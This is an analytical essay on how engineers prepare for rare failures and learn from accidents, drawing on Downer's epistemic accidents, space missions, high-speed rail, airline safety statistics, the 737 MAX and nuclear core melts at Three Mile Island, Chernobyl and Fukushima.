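In 1988 an 18-foot section of fuselage tore off an Aloha Airlines 737 in flight, killing a flight attendant. Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, reports that Boeing had pressurized half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice the number planned for the aircraft's life, without major cracks. But the test fuselage was new, dry and properly bonded, while the Aloha aircraft was 19 years old, had flown in salty air, and had imperfectly glued metal sheets. Salt water got between the sheets, and small cracks around the rivets joined up. Boeing had designed the fuselage so that a tear would stop at reinforcing straps, but this crack ran past them. Downer calls such events "epistemic accidents", meaning accidents caused by reasonable but wrong beliefs. He expects them to be more common in innovative designs.

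The historian Edward Constant objected to this kind of scepticism that "most of our stuff works most of the time." Downer accepts this, but replies that a claim of one failure in a billion hours leaves almost no room for small errors of judgement. His argument is therefore weaker when the aim is only one failure in a thousand uses. The Aloha defect took 19 years to cause an accident, so it would hardly have affected someone who flew only on the day the aircraft was delivered. The Ariane 5 defect was certain to destroy the first flight. Judging the risk of a one-chance transition therefore means estimating how many defects that cause failure on first use are likely to survive the tests.

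### Designing for unknown faults

The strongest reply to Downer is that engineers know their models are incomplete and design accordingly. They design aircraft structures to carry one and a half times the largest load they expect in service. They also add backups and prefer parts that have worked elsewhere. None of these precautions requires them to foresee the exact cause of a failure. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, add that designers can make a system easier to analyse by limiting how many parts interact and keeping the interactions simple.

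The Aloha accident gives this reply some support. The straps failed to stop the crack, but the rest of the structure held together with a large part of the cabin roof missing, and the pilots landed. Boeing had not designed the aircraft to survive that much damage. It survived partly through luck and partly through strength that Boeing had built in for other reasons.

These precautions work better for some technologies than for others. A beam that safely carries 100 tonnes will normally carry 90, so extra strength protects it against a wide range of surprises. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software may handle two inputs correctly and fail on one between them, and that its designers can't make it 50 percent stronger. Backups help little when one cause can disable them all, as with the 747's engines. A backup can also fail unnoticed while idle, and the equipment that switches to it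 can fail too. Proven parts offer less assurance in a new system, as with Ariane 5, whose software had been proven on a different rocket.

The reply weakens Downer's conclusion but doesn't refute his premise. Engineers can protect a system against causes they have not imagined, but they still need to know roughly what kind of failure to expect. They have to judge whether a margin is wide enough, or whether an old part will work in a new place, and these are also judgements of similarity.

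### Three successes at the first attempt

NASA launched the James Webb Space Telescope in December 2021. On its way to a point 1.5 million kilometres from Earth, the telescope had to unfold a 6.5-metre mirror and a five-layer sunshield the size of a tennis court. The deployment succeeded, although NASA had counted 344 single points of failure, most of them in this phase, and no astronaut could have gone to repair the telescope.

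The James Webb Space Telescope's sunshield was new, and no mirror that large had been folded for launch before. Telescopes on the ground had already used segmented mirrors, and other spacecraft had used similar motors, hinges and release devices. Engineers repeatedly folded and unfolded the full-size sunshield, though only in Earth's gravity, and kept the telescope in a cold vacuum chamber for about 100 days. The sunshield tore during practice deployments, and in 2018 a test with noise as loud as a launch shook fasteners loose from its covers. Engineers repaired these faults before launch, which came about 14 years later than NASA had first planned. During the real deployment, controllers sent commands in stages and could stop to examine unexpected readings.

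The main antenna of NASA's Galileo probe stuck while unfolding in 1991, although similar antennas had already opened on satellites. Its lubricant had probably worn away during years of storage and road transport. The Hubble telescope reached orbit in 1990 with a misshapen mirror because its makers had measured the mirror with a wrongly assembled instrument. The failure was recoverable only because astronauts could reach the telescope.

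The Curiosity rover landed on Mars in August 2012. It weighed about 900 kilograms, too much for the airbags that had cushioned earlier rovers. Instead, a rocket-powered stage lowered it to the ground on nylon cords, a method NASA calls the sky crane. Engineers could not rehearse the full descent on Earth, where gravity is stronger and the air much thicker. They tested the parachute in a wind tunnel, flew the radar on a helicopter and a jet, and simulated the landing many times under varied conditions.

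Much of the equipment was based on earlier designs. The parachute and engines came from designs for the Viking landers of 1976, and the guidance method came from the Apollo capsules. The engineers did not assume that the older designs were safe to reuse. When they tested the heat-shield material from earlier Mars landers under the harsher conditions Curiosity would face, it failed, so they switched to a material that had protected a capsule returning from a comet. The launch was delayed two years because other parts were late. NASA used the sky crane successfully again in 2021.

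Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999, shows how a test can miss an interaction. When its legs unfolded, they probably jolted the sensors meant to detect the ground, causing the computer to shut off the engines while the lander was still in the air. Engineers had tested the legs with the sensors wired incorrectly, and they did not repeat the test after fixing the wiring.

Japan's first Shinkansen line opened in 1964. In its first 60 years the Shinkansen network had no passenger deaths from derailments or collisions, though in 1995 a passenger died after a closing door caught him. Daily service at 210 kilometres an hour was new, and so was combining cab signals with automatic speed control. But electric trains with motors in many carriages were familiar in Japan, and French locomotives had reached 331 kilometres an hour in 1955. Japanese National Railways tested two prototype trains on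 a completed section of the line from 1962 and reached 256 kilometres an hour. It also eliminated several old hazards by giving the trains their own tracks, without level crossings or freight traffic. For the first year, the trains ran more slowly while the new track bed settled.

The long record reflects both preparation and learning by doing, since operators added protection against derailment after an earthquake derailed a train in 2004. The first year is better evidence about preparation. About 60 trains ran each day, which makes some 22,000 runs in the year. None had a fatal accident, so the 95 percent upper bound on the fatal accident rate is about one in 7,000 runs. This is far from enough to prove the safety that the line later achieved, but it would be impressive for a technology that people needed to use only once.

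High-speed railways elsewhere have had fatal accidents. In 1998 a wheel broke on a German train at Eschede, and 101 people died. The operator had introduced that type of wheel after the trains entered service, to reduce vibration, so the original trials had not covered it. In 2011 a signalling failure in China led to a collision near Wenzhou that killed 40. Both accidents happened years after the services opened.

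### The problem of choosing successes

People remember these three projects largely because they worked. If a hundred teams each had an even chance of success, about fifty would succeed, and their histories would probably describe a lot of careful preparation, but so might the histories of the teams that failed. A single success is also weak statistical evidence, because at 95 percent confidence it rules out only failure probabilities above 95 percent.

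Choosing a group of attempts before looking at the results gives a fairer test. From 1971 to 2021, NASA's landers succeeded in nine of ten attempts at Mars, leaving out two small impact probes that travelled with Mars Polar Lander. Landers from other countries that got as far as Mars succeeded once in seven attempts, if the Soviet Mars 3, which stopped transmitting within two minutes of landing, is counted as a failure. NASA's three new landing methods, Viking's rockets, the airbags of 1997 and the sky crane, all worked the first time. The one NASA lander that failed, Mars Polar Lander, used rockets and legs, as Viking had, but had a much smaller budget. This is some evidence that the quality of preparation mattered more than novelty, though NASA's later teams also had the experience of its earlier landings.

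Each programme's first attempt to land on Mars is closer to a test of preparation alone. The United States and China succeeded, while the Soviet Union, the British-led Beagle 2 team and the European Space Agency failed. Five attempts are too few to give a reliable success rate, and the conditions were unequal. The first Soviet landers arrived in 1971 during a dust storm that covered the planet, and their controllers could not postpone the descent. The American Viking 1 reached Mars in June 1976 and stayed in orbit for a month while its controllers looked for a safer place to land.

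## Commercial aviation

From 1968 to 1977, one airline passenger died for every 350,000 who boarded a flight. From 2018 to 2022, one died for every 13.7 million. Arnold Barnett, a professor at MIT, has been compiling these figures for decades. The MIT News article *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* gives the full series from his latest paper, written with Jan Reig Torra.

| Period | Boardings per passenger death |
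|---|---|
| 1968–77 | 350,000 |
| 1978–87 | 750,000 |
| 1988–97 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–17 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–22 | 13.7 million |

A passenger's risk of dying on a commercial flight has roughly halved every decade and is now about 39 times lower than at the start of the period studied. This risk is the number of passengers killed divided by the number carried. It ignores distance because a flight's length barely affects its risk.

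In the slide presentation *Airline Safety*, Barnett explains why he stopped using an earlier measure, the chance of dying on a randomly chosen flight. That measure weights each crash by the share of passengers killed, so a crash that kills everyone aboard a 737 counts the same whether the plane was full or two-thirds empty. From 2008 to 2017, the aircraft in fatal accidents carried 62 passengers on average, compared with 102 for all flights, so the older measure overstated the risk to a typical passenger.

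Neither measure shows why fewer people die. Barnett's series includes deliberate attacks, so better airport security improves the results. Cabins that burn more slowly also improve them by giving passengers time to get out, even if just as many aircraft crash.

### The accidents of 2025 and 2026

Fatal accidents have become so rare that one crash can change a year's results. According to ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, fatal accidents in scheduled service fell from 10 in 2024 to 4 in 2025, but deaths rose from 296 to 387. The increase was mainly due to the crash of an Air India Boeing 787 just after takeoff from Ahmedabad on 12 June, which killed 260 people. Even so, the 2025 death rate was 78 per billion passengers, or about one per 13 million, close to Barnett's average for 2018–22.

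The published totals depend heavily on definitions. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counts eight fatal accidents in 2025 and 394 deaths on board. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) lists only 67, mainly because it leaves out the Air India crash, whose cause investigators had not yet classified. Averages over several years are more informative. IATA counted one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights from 2012 to 2016 and one per 5.6 million from 2021 to 2025.

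Some recent accidents had familiar causes. In January 2025 a regional jet approaching Washington's Reagan airport collided with an army helicopter, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. FlightGlobal's *How deadly jet crashes affected airliner safety figures in 2025* cites the US accident investigators' finding that officials had ignored many reports of near misses there. The Federal Aviation Administration changed the helicopter routes after the collision. In March 2026 an Air Canada Express jet hit a fire truck while landing at New York's LaGuardia airport. *The 7 Deadliest US Aviation Accidents of 2026 So Far* (Adogla-Bessa, 2026) reports that both pilots died and more than 40 people were hurt.

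### The Comet and metal fatigue

The Comet began carrying passengers in May 1952. On 10 January 1954 one broke up in the air near Elba, killing all 35 people aboard. The airline stopped flying Comets while engineers made dozens of changes to guard against every cause they thought plausible, especially fire, but they missed the actual cause. Flights resumed on 23 March, and on 8 April another Comet broke up near Naples with 21 people aboard.

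Government engineers at Farnborough then put a whole Comet in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the cabin pressure to imitate flights. The cabin burst after the equivalent of 3,057 flights, including 1,221 actual flights before the test. The Comet lost near Elba had made 1,290 flights and the one lost near Naples about 900. De Havilland's test section had survived more than 16,000 pressure cycles, but the company had previously tested the same section at about twice the normal pressure, which stretched the metal around the openings and made it unusually resistant to fatigue.

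De Havilland redesigned the fuselage, and the Comet 4 entered service in October 1958. The early Comets flew too little for a good before-and-after comparison, but their accident rate can be roughly estimated. Fewer than 20 of them carried passengers. If each made about 1,000 flights, their three fatal accidents with passengers aboard (the third was in a storm near Calcutta in 1953) amount to about one in 6,000 flights, a very high rate for an airliner. Even so, the early Comets, aviation's best-known failure of preparation, completed the great majority of their flights, and the fatigue defect posed almost no danger during each aircraft's first few hundred flights.

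The tank test required no information that only a crash could reveal, so De Havilland could have run it on a new Comet fuselage before 1952. It would probably have found the weakness. The crashes gave people a reason to pay for the test and do it properly.

Fatigue accidents later led regulators to set requirements for new designs. In 1956 American rules began to accept fail-safe structures. In 1977 a Boeing 707 freighter lost part of its tail near Lusaka, Zambia, because a crack had grown unnoticed and the backup structure failed too. The following year the FAA began requiring manufacturers to assume that cracks will occur, calculate how fast they grow and schedule inspections to catch them. In 1998, ten years after the Aloha accident, it also began requiring evidence from full-scale fatigue tests.

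### Flight into terrain

Pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they don't know how close it is. In December 1974 a TWA 727 hit a ridge in Virginia on its way to land, killing all 92 people aboard. The accident soon led the FAA to require large airliners to carry a ground-proximity warning system, which sounds an alarm if the aircraft is approaching the ground too fast. Engineers had already developed the system before the accident.

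Early ground proximity warning systems measured only the height above the ground directly below, so they gave little warning of a steep mountain ahead. In December 1995 an American Airlines 757 flew into a mountain near Cali, Colombia, about 12 seconds after its alarm went off, and 159 people died. Newer systems compare the aircraft's position with a stored map of the terrain and can warn much earlier. The FAA required them throughout the US airliner fleet by March 2005.

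Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) gives worldwide rates for Western-built jets. Over the past 20 years, the share of flights on aircraft with modern navigation computers and terrain warning rose from 68 to 99 percent, while the ten-year average rate of fatal flights into terrain fell by 94 percent. If every such accident had happened to an aircraft without this equipment, the change in the fleet alone would have cut the rate by 97 percent. The figures are therefore consistent with the equipment preventing nearly all of these accidents. But the aircraft without it were also older and probably used airports with poor navigation aids more often, so the equipment may not explain the whole decline.

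Airbus' count leaves out propeller aircraft and Russian-built types. In July 2025 an Antonov An-24 turboprop flew into the ground about 15 kilometres short of the runway at Tynda, in Russia, killing 48 people. Calder reports in *How safe was air travel in 2025?* that the crew was approaching in poor weather using a simple radio beacon, a method few airports still use.

### Wind shear

A thunderstorm can produce a microburst, a column of sinking air that spreads out when it reaches the ground. An aircraft that flies through one near the runway first meets a headwind, which increases its lift, so the pilot may reduce power. Seconds later the aircraft meets a tailwind and starts to sink, perhaps at too low an altitude to recover.

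In June 1975 an Eastern Air Lines 727 crashed on its approach to New York's Kennedy airport, killing 113 people. The meteorologist Ted Fujita proposed that a microburst, a small, intense downdraft, had caused the crash. Many of his colleagues doubted this until he and others observed microbursts with Doppler radar near Chicago in 1978 and Denver in 1982. Another crash, at Dallas in August 1985, killed 137 people. In 1988 the FAA ordered airlines to install wind-shear warning equipment and train pilots to escape wind shear, and from 1994 many large airports got radar that could detect microbursts.

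According to NASA, wind shear caused or contributed to 26 major airline accidents in the United States from 1964 to 1985, which killed 620 people. The last fatal microburst crash of a US airliner was at Charlotte, North Carolina, in July 1994. If general progress alone had made wind-shear accidents ten times rarer, three or four more would still have occurred since then, even with no growth in traffic, so the measures aimed specifically at wind shear almost certainly helped.

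Researchers learned what a microburst looks like, how common it is and how to detect it largely from radar studies in which nobody was hurt. Crashes involving microbursts mainly showed that there was something to explain, although the case is often treated as pure learning from accidents.

### What airlines learn from each other

Case histories do not show whether airlines as a group become safer because of their accidents. Haunschild and Sullivan tested this with data on accidents and incidents at US airlines from 1983 to 1997. They compared each airline's later accident rate with the number of earlier events and the variety of their causes.

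Airlines whose past errors had many different causes later had lower accident rates than airlines whose errors had similar causes. Haunschild and Sullivan argue that people tend to settle for a simple explanation of similar accidents, such as pilot error, but have to search more deeply when the causes vary. This mainly benefited specialist airlines. Generalists, which are more complex organisations, learned instead from other airlines' experience and from general improvements in technology.

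The study supports the view that airlines learn from failure and that how much they learn depends on what they do afterwards. Its evidence is observational, so airlines with varied accidents might have differed from the others in ways the statistics did not account for. It also covers a period when jets were decades old and most of the common defects had gone, so it can't show how much airlines learned from accidents in the 1960s.

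### How much of the fall came from experience?

Barnett's figures fell 39-fold, far more than a rough calculation from the Duane curve would predict. Judging from the traffic figures that Airbus and Boeing publish, jets had made around 40 million flights by the middle of his first period and over 800 million by the middle of his last. With a growth rate of 0.5, which Duane thought typical, a twentyfold increase in cumulative flights would cut the failure rate about 4.5-fold. With 0.34, the average from military programmes, the cut would be less than threefold.

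Passenger deaths are not the same as equipment failures, but the gap is wide. The calculation is only weak evidence against learning by doing in general, since many new designs, training methods and rules were responses to accidents. But it suggests that this learning improved safety mainly through changes to aircraft and how people flew them.

Barnett and Reig Torra sort countries into three groups by safety record. From 2018 to 2022, passengers in the least safe group were 36.5 times as likely to die per boarding as those in the safest. Airlines in poorer countries fly many of the same aircraft models and have access to accident reports too, so much of the safety of the best airlines must come from maintenance, training and supervision, which an airline doesn't get by buying the aircraft.

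The design of the aircraft matters as well. Airbus divides jets into four generations:

| Generation | In service from | Main novelty | Fatal accidents per million flights, latest ten-year average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1952 | Early autopilots | 2.45 (to about 1981) |
| 2 | 1964 | Better autopilots, automatic throttles | 1.11 (to about 2008) |
| 3 | 1980 | Electronic displays, navigation computers | 0.14 (to 2025) |
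| 4 | 1988 | Fly-by-wire | 0.04 (to 2025) |

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers pass on the pilot's commands and can limit those that would make the aircraft stall or bank too steeply. The first generation can't fairly be compared with the fourth, because crews in the 1970s had worse weather forecasts, air traffic control and training. But third- and fourth-generation aircraft flew alongside each other from 2016 to 2025, and the newer ones had less than a third of the fatal accident rate.

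Over the whole record, fatal loss-of-control accidents were 91 percent rarer in fourth-generation aircraft than in third-generation aircraft, while fatal accidents in which an aircraft ran off the runway were 60 percent rarer. Fly-by-wire protection directly targets loss of control, so the larger fall in those accidents suggests that the technology caused much of the improvement.

The comparison may make the newest aircraft look safer than they are. Third-generation jets are older on average, and many now carry cargo. The two that had fatal accidents in late 2025 were freighters, a 32-year-old 747 in October and a 34-year-old MD-11 in November. Airbus also has a commercial interest, since its aircraft make 79 percent of fourth-generation flights. It puts the Boeing 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, in the third generation, and it leaves out the Air India 787 crash until investigators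 classify the cause. Moving the MAX's two crashes to the fourth generation and adding Air India's would narrow the gap but not close it.

### How new types start out

Airbus's charts begin only in each generation's tenth year, so they can't show whether new types start out dangerous. The histories of individual types give a better idea. The Airbus A320, the first fly-by-wire airliner, entered service in 1988 and had three fatal crashes in less than four years. In the last, near Strasbourg in January 1992, the crew probably meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees but had the autopilot in a mode that read the same digits as 3,300 feet per minute, a much steeper descent. Airbus changed the display to make the two settings look different. The aircraft also had no ground-proximity warning system, which the United States had begun requiring 17 years earlier but France did not yet require.

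Later types have done much better. The Boeing 777 carried passengers for 18 years before its first fatal accident, in 2013, and the 787 for more than 13. The Airbus A380 has never had one. These aircraft had terrain and wind-shear warnings from the start or soon after, and they benefited from fatigue rules and crew training shaped by earlier accidents. The 777's designers could also study what had confused pilots in the A320. Better analysis also helped, through computer models of structures, flight simulators and laboratory rigs on which engineers ran the control systems together before the first flight.

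Like the fault in the A320's display, the 787's early battery fault was in something new, where experience with older aircraft offered little guidance. The 787 was the first airliner to rely on large lithium-ion batteries, and Boeing had estimated that one would emit smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. In January 2013 it happened twice in two weeks, when the whole fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours. Nobody died, but regulators grounded the 787 for about three months while Boeing redesigned the battery and enclosed it in a steel box.

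Inherited experience probably explains more of the better start than analysis and testing do, since it covers most of what a new airliner has in common with older ones. But the 777's digital flight controls and the 787's largely composite fuselage were new to Boeing's airliners, and neither caused a fatal accident in the early years. For new features like these, analysis and testing seem to have been good enough to prevent most disasters, though far from good enough to support the very low probabilities that engineers sometimes calculated.

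### The 737 MAX

The FAA first certified the Boeing 737 in 1967. For the MAX, Boeing fitted larger engines further forward on the wing, which tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was already climbing steeply. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose back down by moving the horizontal tail. The software relied on only one of the aircraft's two sensors for measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

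On 29 October 2018, a faulty reading from an angle-of-attack sensor caused MCAS, a flight-control program on the Boeing 737 MAX, to push down the nose of a Lion Air plane repeatedly until it hit the sea off Indonesia, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019, the same software brought down an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX, killing 157 people.

In its safety assessment, Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate by mistake, and assumed that pilots would recognise the problem within seconds and correct it, as they would for other faults in the tail controls. Boeing's simulator tests of this did not include the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off at the same time. Boeing had also made the software much more powerful during development without fully revising the assessment. The good record of earlier 737s made the MAX look more proven than it was. Because the FAA certified the MAX as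 a modified 737, it let Boeing keep an older system of cockpit alerts that would not have met the rules for a new design.

The learning process was also too slow. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA estimated that the fault could cause about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it. The agency warned pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The Ethiopian crash came less than five months after Lion Air's.

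The 737 MAX had two fatal crashes in roughly 650,000 flights before regulators grounded it in March 2019, a rate of about 3 per million. The previous version of the 737 has had about 0.08 fatal hull losses (crashes that destroy the aircraft and kill someone) per million departures, according to Boeing. Although the MAX was a modified version of one of the world's most familiar airliners, its early record was close to that of the earliest jets and a few other retired types, which had 3.04 fatal hull losses per million departures.

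Boeing then made MCAS compare both sensors and limited how far and how often it could move the tail. The MAX began returning to service in late 2020. Based on Boeing's figures, the MAX had made about 7.4 million departures by the end of 2025, with no more fatal hull losses. At the original rate, there would have been around 20 since the correction. The correction clearly worked, but the record isn't long enough to show that the MAX is as safe as the version before it.

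Downer calls the flaws behind the MAX crashes avoidable, unlike the obscure faults that he thinks no assessment could reliably find. This seems right, because an analyst could have identified the danger on paper by asking what would happen if the one sensor failed and the pilots didn't respond quickly. The crashes are therefore weak evidence that analysis has an unavoidable limit. They more strongly suggest that an organisation under pressure may analyse risks much less well than it could, even with decades of experience and a regulator checking its work. In 2020 Congress required manufacturers to disclose more about such systems and told the FAA to review its assumptions about how pilots respond, so these crashes have also informed later preparation.

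### Why aviation can learn so much

No other dangerous technology of this complexity has been used so often. By Boeing's count, large Western-built jets have made 998 million departures since 1959 and had 2,219 accidents, 645 of them fatal, in which more than 30,000 people on board died. The industry gained an enormous amount of evidence from this record, including from the accidents that killed those people. It could keep learning because each accident, however terrible, destroyed only one or two aircraft out of thousands.

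Manufacturers build the same aircraft model for decades and change it gradually, so many aircraft are alike. When investigators find a defect in one, a regulator can order it fixed in hundreds of others.

Investigators of the Comet crashes had to reconstruct the flights from wreckage on the seabed. David Warren, an Australian scientist who had taken part in discussions of the crashes, proposed recording cockpit conversation along with instrument readings. American rules required flight data recorders on large jets from the late 1950s and cockpit voice recorders from the 1960s. With both recorders, investigators can often establish what happened even when everyone aboard has died. This matters most for rare faults that might not recur for years.

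Most countries with large airlines also have accident investigators who are independent of the airlines, the manufacturers and the regulator. Under international rules, the sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame, and the report must be public. However, IATA found that governments had completed reports as the rules require for only 63 percent of accidents from 2019 to 2023. The share was 81 percent in Russia and its neighbours and 78 percent in North America, but only 19 percent in Africa, which also had the highest accident rate of any region in 2025.

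## Nuclear power

A reactor's fuel keeps giving off heat after operators stop the chain reaction, so it needs cooling for days afterwards. If the cooling fails for long enough, the core melts. The best-known core melts at power stations happened at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986 and at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011. Nuclear engineers have had only a handful of serious accidents to learn from, compared with hundreds of fatal ones in aviation.

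The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, also called WASH-1400, was published before all three accidents and put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 for each year that an American reactor runs. Benjamin and colleagues compare this with three accidents in about 15,000 reactor-years worldwide, or 1 in 5,000, which is four times the predicted rate. Two of the three came within the first 4,000 reactor-years, at ten times the predicted rate. They conclude that the true risk in 1975 was 4 to 10 times the study's estimate.

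### Counting core melts

The result depends heavily on what counts. The intervals in the table assume that core melts happen independently and at a constant rate.

| What is counted | Core melts | Reactor-years | Rate per reactor-year | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American reactors since Three Mile Island's generation | 1 | 4,300 | 1 in 4,300 | 1 in 170,000 to 1 in 770 |
| The three accidents | 3 | 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 24,000 to 1 in 1,700 |
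| The same, with Fukushima as three reactors | 5 | 15,000 | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 9,200 to 1 in 1,300 |
| Early and experimental reactors included, Fukushima as one | 10 | 14,500 | 1 in 1,450 | 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 790 |

The first row covers American power reactors of the generation that the Reactor Safety Study examined, excluding early experimental ones. Its reactor-years come from *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018), which also counts Fukushima as three and gives a rounder interval of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. The ten core melts in the last row come from *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?* (Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, 2012). They include partial melts, such as one in a sodium-cooled reactor in California in 1959, and half of the ten had happened by 1969.

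One tsunami disabled all three of the reactors ruined at Fukushima, so they provide little more evidence than a single accident about how often operators lose control of a plant. The interval in the third row is too narrow because it treats the three losses as independent. An insurer who pays for ruined reactors should still count three losses.

The prediction was less wrong than the fourfold gap suggests. At 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, 15,000 reactor-years would produce 0.75 core melts on average, with about a 4 percent chance of three or more. The study also gave an upper bound of 3 in 10,000, according to Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, which is above the rate of 2 in 10,000 for the three accidents. American reactors alone would be expected to have 0.2 core melts, so the chance of at least one was roughly one in five, and one occurred, at Three Mile Island. The tenfold gap is the least fair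 comparison because its count ends soon after the second accident.

One core melt in 4,300 reactor-years is also consistent with a true rate of 1 in 1,000, so none of this shows that the prediction was right. A better check is whether the accidents followed sequences the analysts had considered, and Benjamin and colleagues think only Fukushima did.

### Three Mile Island

About half the core of the second reactor at Three Mile Island melted in an accident on 28 March 1979, three months after the reactor entered commercial service. The main water pumps stopped, and the reactor shut down automatically. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure and then stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. Because of a misleading gauge, the operators thought the system was too full and cut back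 the emergency cooling. About half an hour into the accident, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, the temperature readings for water leaving the core went off the scale, and the crew blamed faulty instruments.

The Reactor Safety Study treated small leaks of cooling water as an important part of the risk. Benjamin and colleagues point out that it did not account for control-room instruments that would keep the crew from recognising such a leak.

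The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island was nearly the same as an earlier one. On 24 September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which also had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor, and the operators there also cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at only 9 percent power, and they found the open valve and isolated it after about 20 minutes, so the core was unharmed. In February 1978 Bert Dunn, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, warned colleagues that the same mistake at full power could have uncovered the core. He wanted the company to send operators new instructions, but it had not done so when the Three Mile Island accident happened 13 months later.

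Advance preparation still prevented a disaster for the public. About ten hours into the accident, hydrogen from the overheated fuel burned inside the containment, the thick concrete building around the reactor. The pressure rose to about half of what the building was designed to withstand, and the building held. Very little radioactive material escaped, and people nearby received a smaller dose on average than a chest X-ray gives.

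Experience may deserve some of the credit for the containment. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) cites an industry account in which a 1957 reactor fire at Windscale, England, led to the general principle of multiple barriers against a release. But American engineers had built a steel sphere around a test reactor at West Milton, New York, several years earlier. They could see that a strong building would help if a core ever melted, without foreseeing the stuck valve of 1979.

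### Chernobyl

The Chernobyl reactor was an RBMK, a Soviet design. At low power, the chain reaction in an RBMK sped up as its cooling water turned to steam, and the added heat produced more steam. Its control rods had graphite tips that could briefly increase the power as the rods entered the core. On 26 April 1986 the crew was running a test at low power, with some safety systems switched off and almost all the rods withdrawn. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, the power surged and the reactor exploded. The reactor had no containment like the one that held at Three Mile Island.

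Benjamin and colleagues class Chernobyl as an accident outside existing risk analyses, which did not cover operators actively doing the wrong thing. But Soviet specialists knew about the flaws in the design. An accident at the Leningrad plant in 1975 had damaged fuel in an RBMK and shown how unstable the type could be. In 1983, physicists measured the effect of the rod tips during start-up tests of a new RBMK at Ignalina in Lithuania. The designers proposed changes but had not made them at Chernobyl by 1986, and the operators there did not know that the shutdown button could be dangerous.

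The underlying lesson was even older. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette report that the 1955 partial meltdown of EBR-I, a small experimental reactor in Idaho, led to a design rule that rising power must tend to slow the chain reaction. The RBMK design violated this rule at low power, so the knowledge gained from that accident did not prevent the Chernobyl explosion three decades later. Engineers altered the rods and cores of the remaining RBMKs after the explosion, although they could have made these changes before it.

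### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9 earthquake cut off the grid supply to Fukushima Daiichi. The running reactors shut down and the diesel generators started. About 50 minutes later a tsunami roughly 14 metres high flooded most of the generators and electrical equipment. Three reactor cores melted over the following days.

The plant's owner, TEPCO, had prepared for a tsunami of about 6 metres. In 2008 its engineers calculated that an earthquake of a kind government seismologists considered possible could send water up to 15.7 metres above sea level at the site. Executives asked an engineering society to study the matter further, and TEPCO built no new sea defences in the next three years. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque add that evidence of waves above 10 metres in the area emerged in the 1980s, and that TEPCO and a regulator too close to the industry ignored it.

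Japanese courts later acquitted TEPCO executives of criminal negligence, finding the 2008 tsunami estimate too unreliable to have required shutting the plant down. That doubt was reasonable for so expensive a step, but waterproofing the electrical rooms or putting spare generators uphill would have cost much less, and even an uncertain estimate justified doing either. One air-cooled generator at Daiichi survived, and operators used it to save the two newest reactors.

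The Onagawa plant was closer to the earthquake than Fukushima Daiichi, but its planners had studied historical tsunamis and built it almost 15 metres above the sea, so the wave did little damage. Fukushima Daini, a few miles south of Daiichi, also avoided a core melt. Wheatley and colleagues credit this to skilful operators and to one power line, out of four, that kept working, so luck played a part as well as preparation.

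Hindsight makes all these warnings look clearer than they were. Engineers also write memos about faults that never cause an accident, and judging how much attention Dunn's memo deserved would require a count of those. Still, people learned of the faults without destroying a reactor, through a harmless incident in Ohio, a start-up test in Lithuania and a calculation in Tokyo. This weakens the case that only disasters could have revealed these dangers, although it took disasters to make people act.

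### Has the accident rate fallen?

The three core melts alone are hardly enough to show whether the risk has changed. If it had stayed constant, there would still be about an 18 percent chance that at least two of the three accidents would fall in the first 4,000 of 15,000 reactor-years.

Escobar Rangel and Lévêque fitted four statistical models to their ten core melts, with very different results.

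| Model | Estimated yearly risk per reactor in 2010 | After including Fukushima |
|---|---|---|
| Constant risk | 1 in 1,600 | 1 in 1,500 |
| Constant risk, combined with an earlier PRA | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 2,300 |
| Steady decline | 1 in 103,000 | 1 in 31,000 |
| Recent years count for more | 1 in 23,000 | 1 in 500 |

In the steady-decline model, risk falls by about 11 percent a year. Much of that decline comes from the early reactors, which had many core melts in few years of operation. The researchers prefer the last model, in which the weight of past evidence shrinks by about 19 percent a year, because a test rejected the assumption that accidents in different years are unrelated. In their results table, Fukushima multiplies this model's risk estimate by 44, although their abstract gives a factor of ten. Reactors elsewhere did not become 44 times as dangerous in March 2011, and a model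 that discounts past evidence so quickly will produce large swings in estimated risk whenever a rare event happens.

Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette tried to get more data by counting smaller events. They searched published sources for accidents at nuclear facilities, including mines and fuel plants, that killed someone or caused at least $50,000 in damage, and found 174 from 1946 to 2014. To study the trend, they divided the number of events each year that cost at least $20 million by the number of reactors in operation. The rate fell from the 1970s, dropped sharply after Chernobyl and then stayed roughly level. They estimated this later rate at 0.002 to 0.003 events per reactor per year, or about one a year worldwide.

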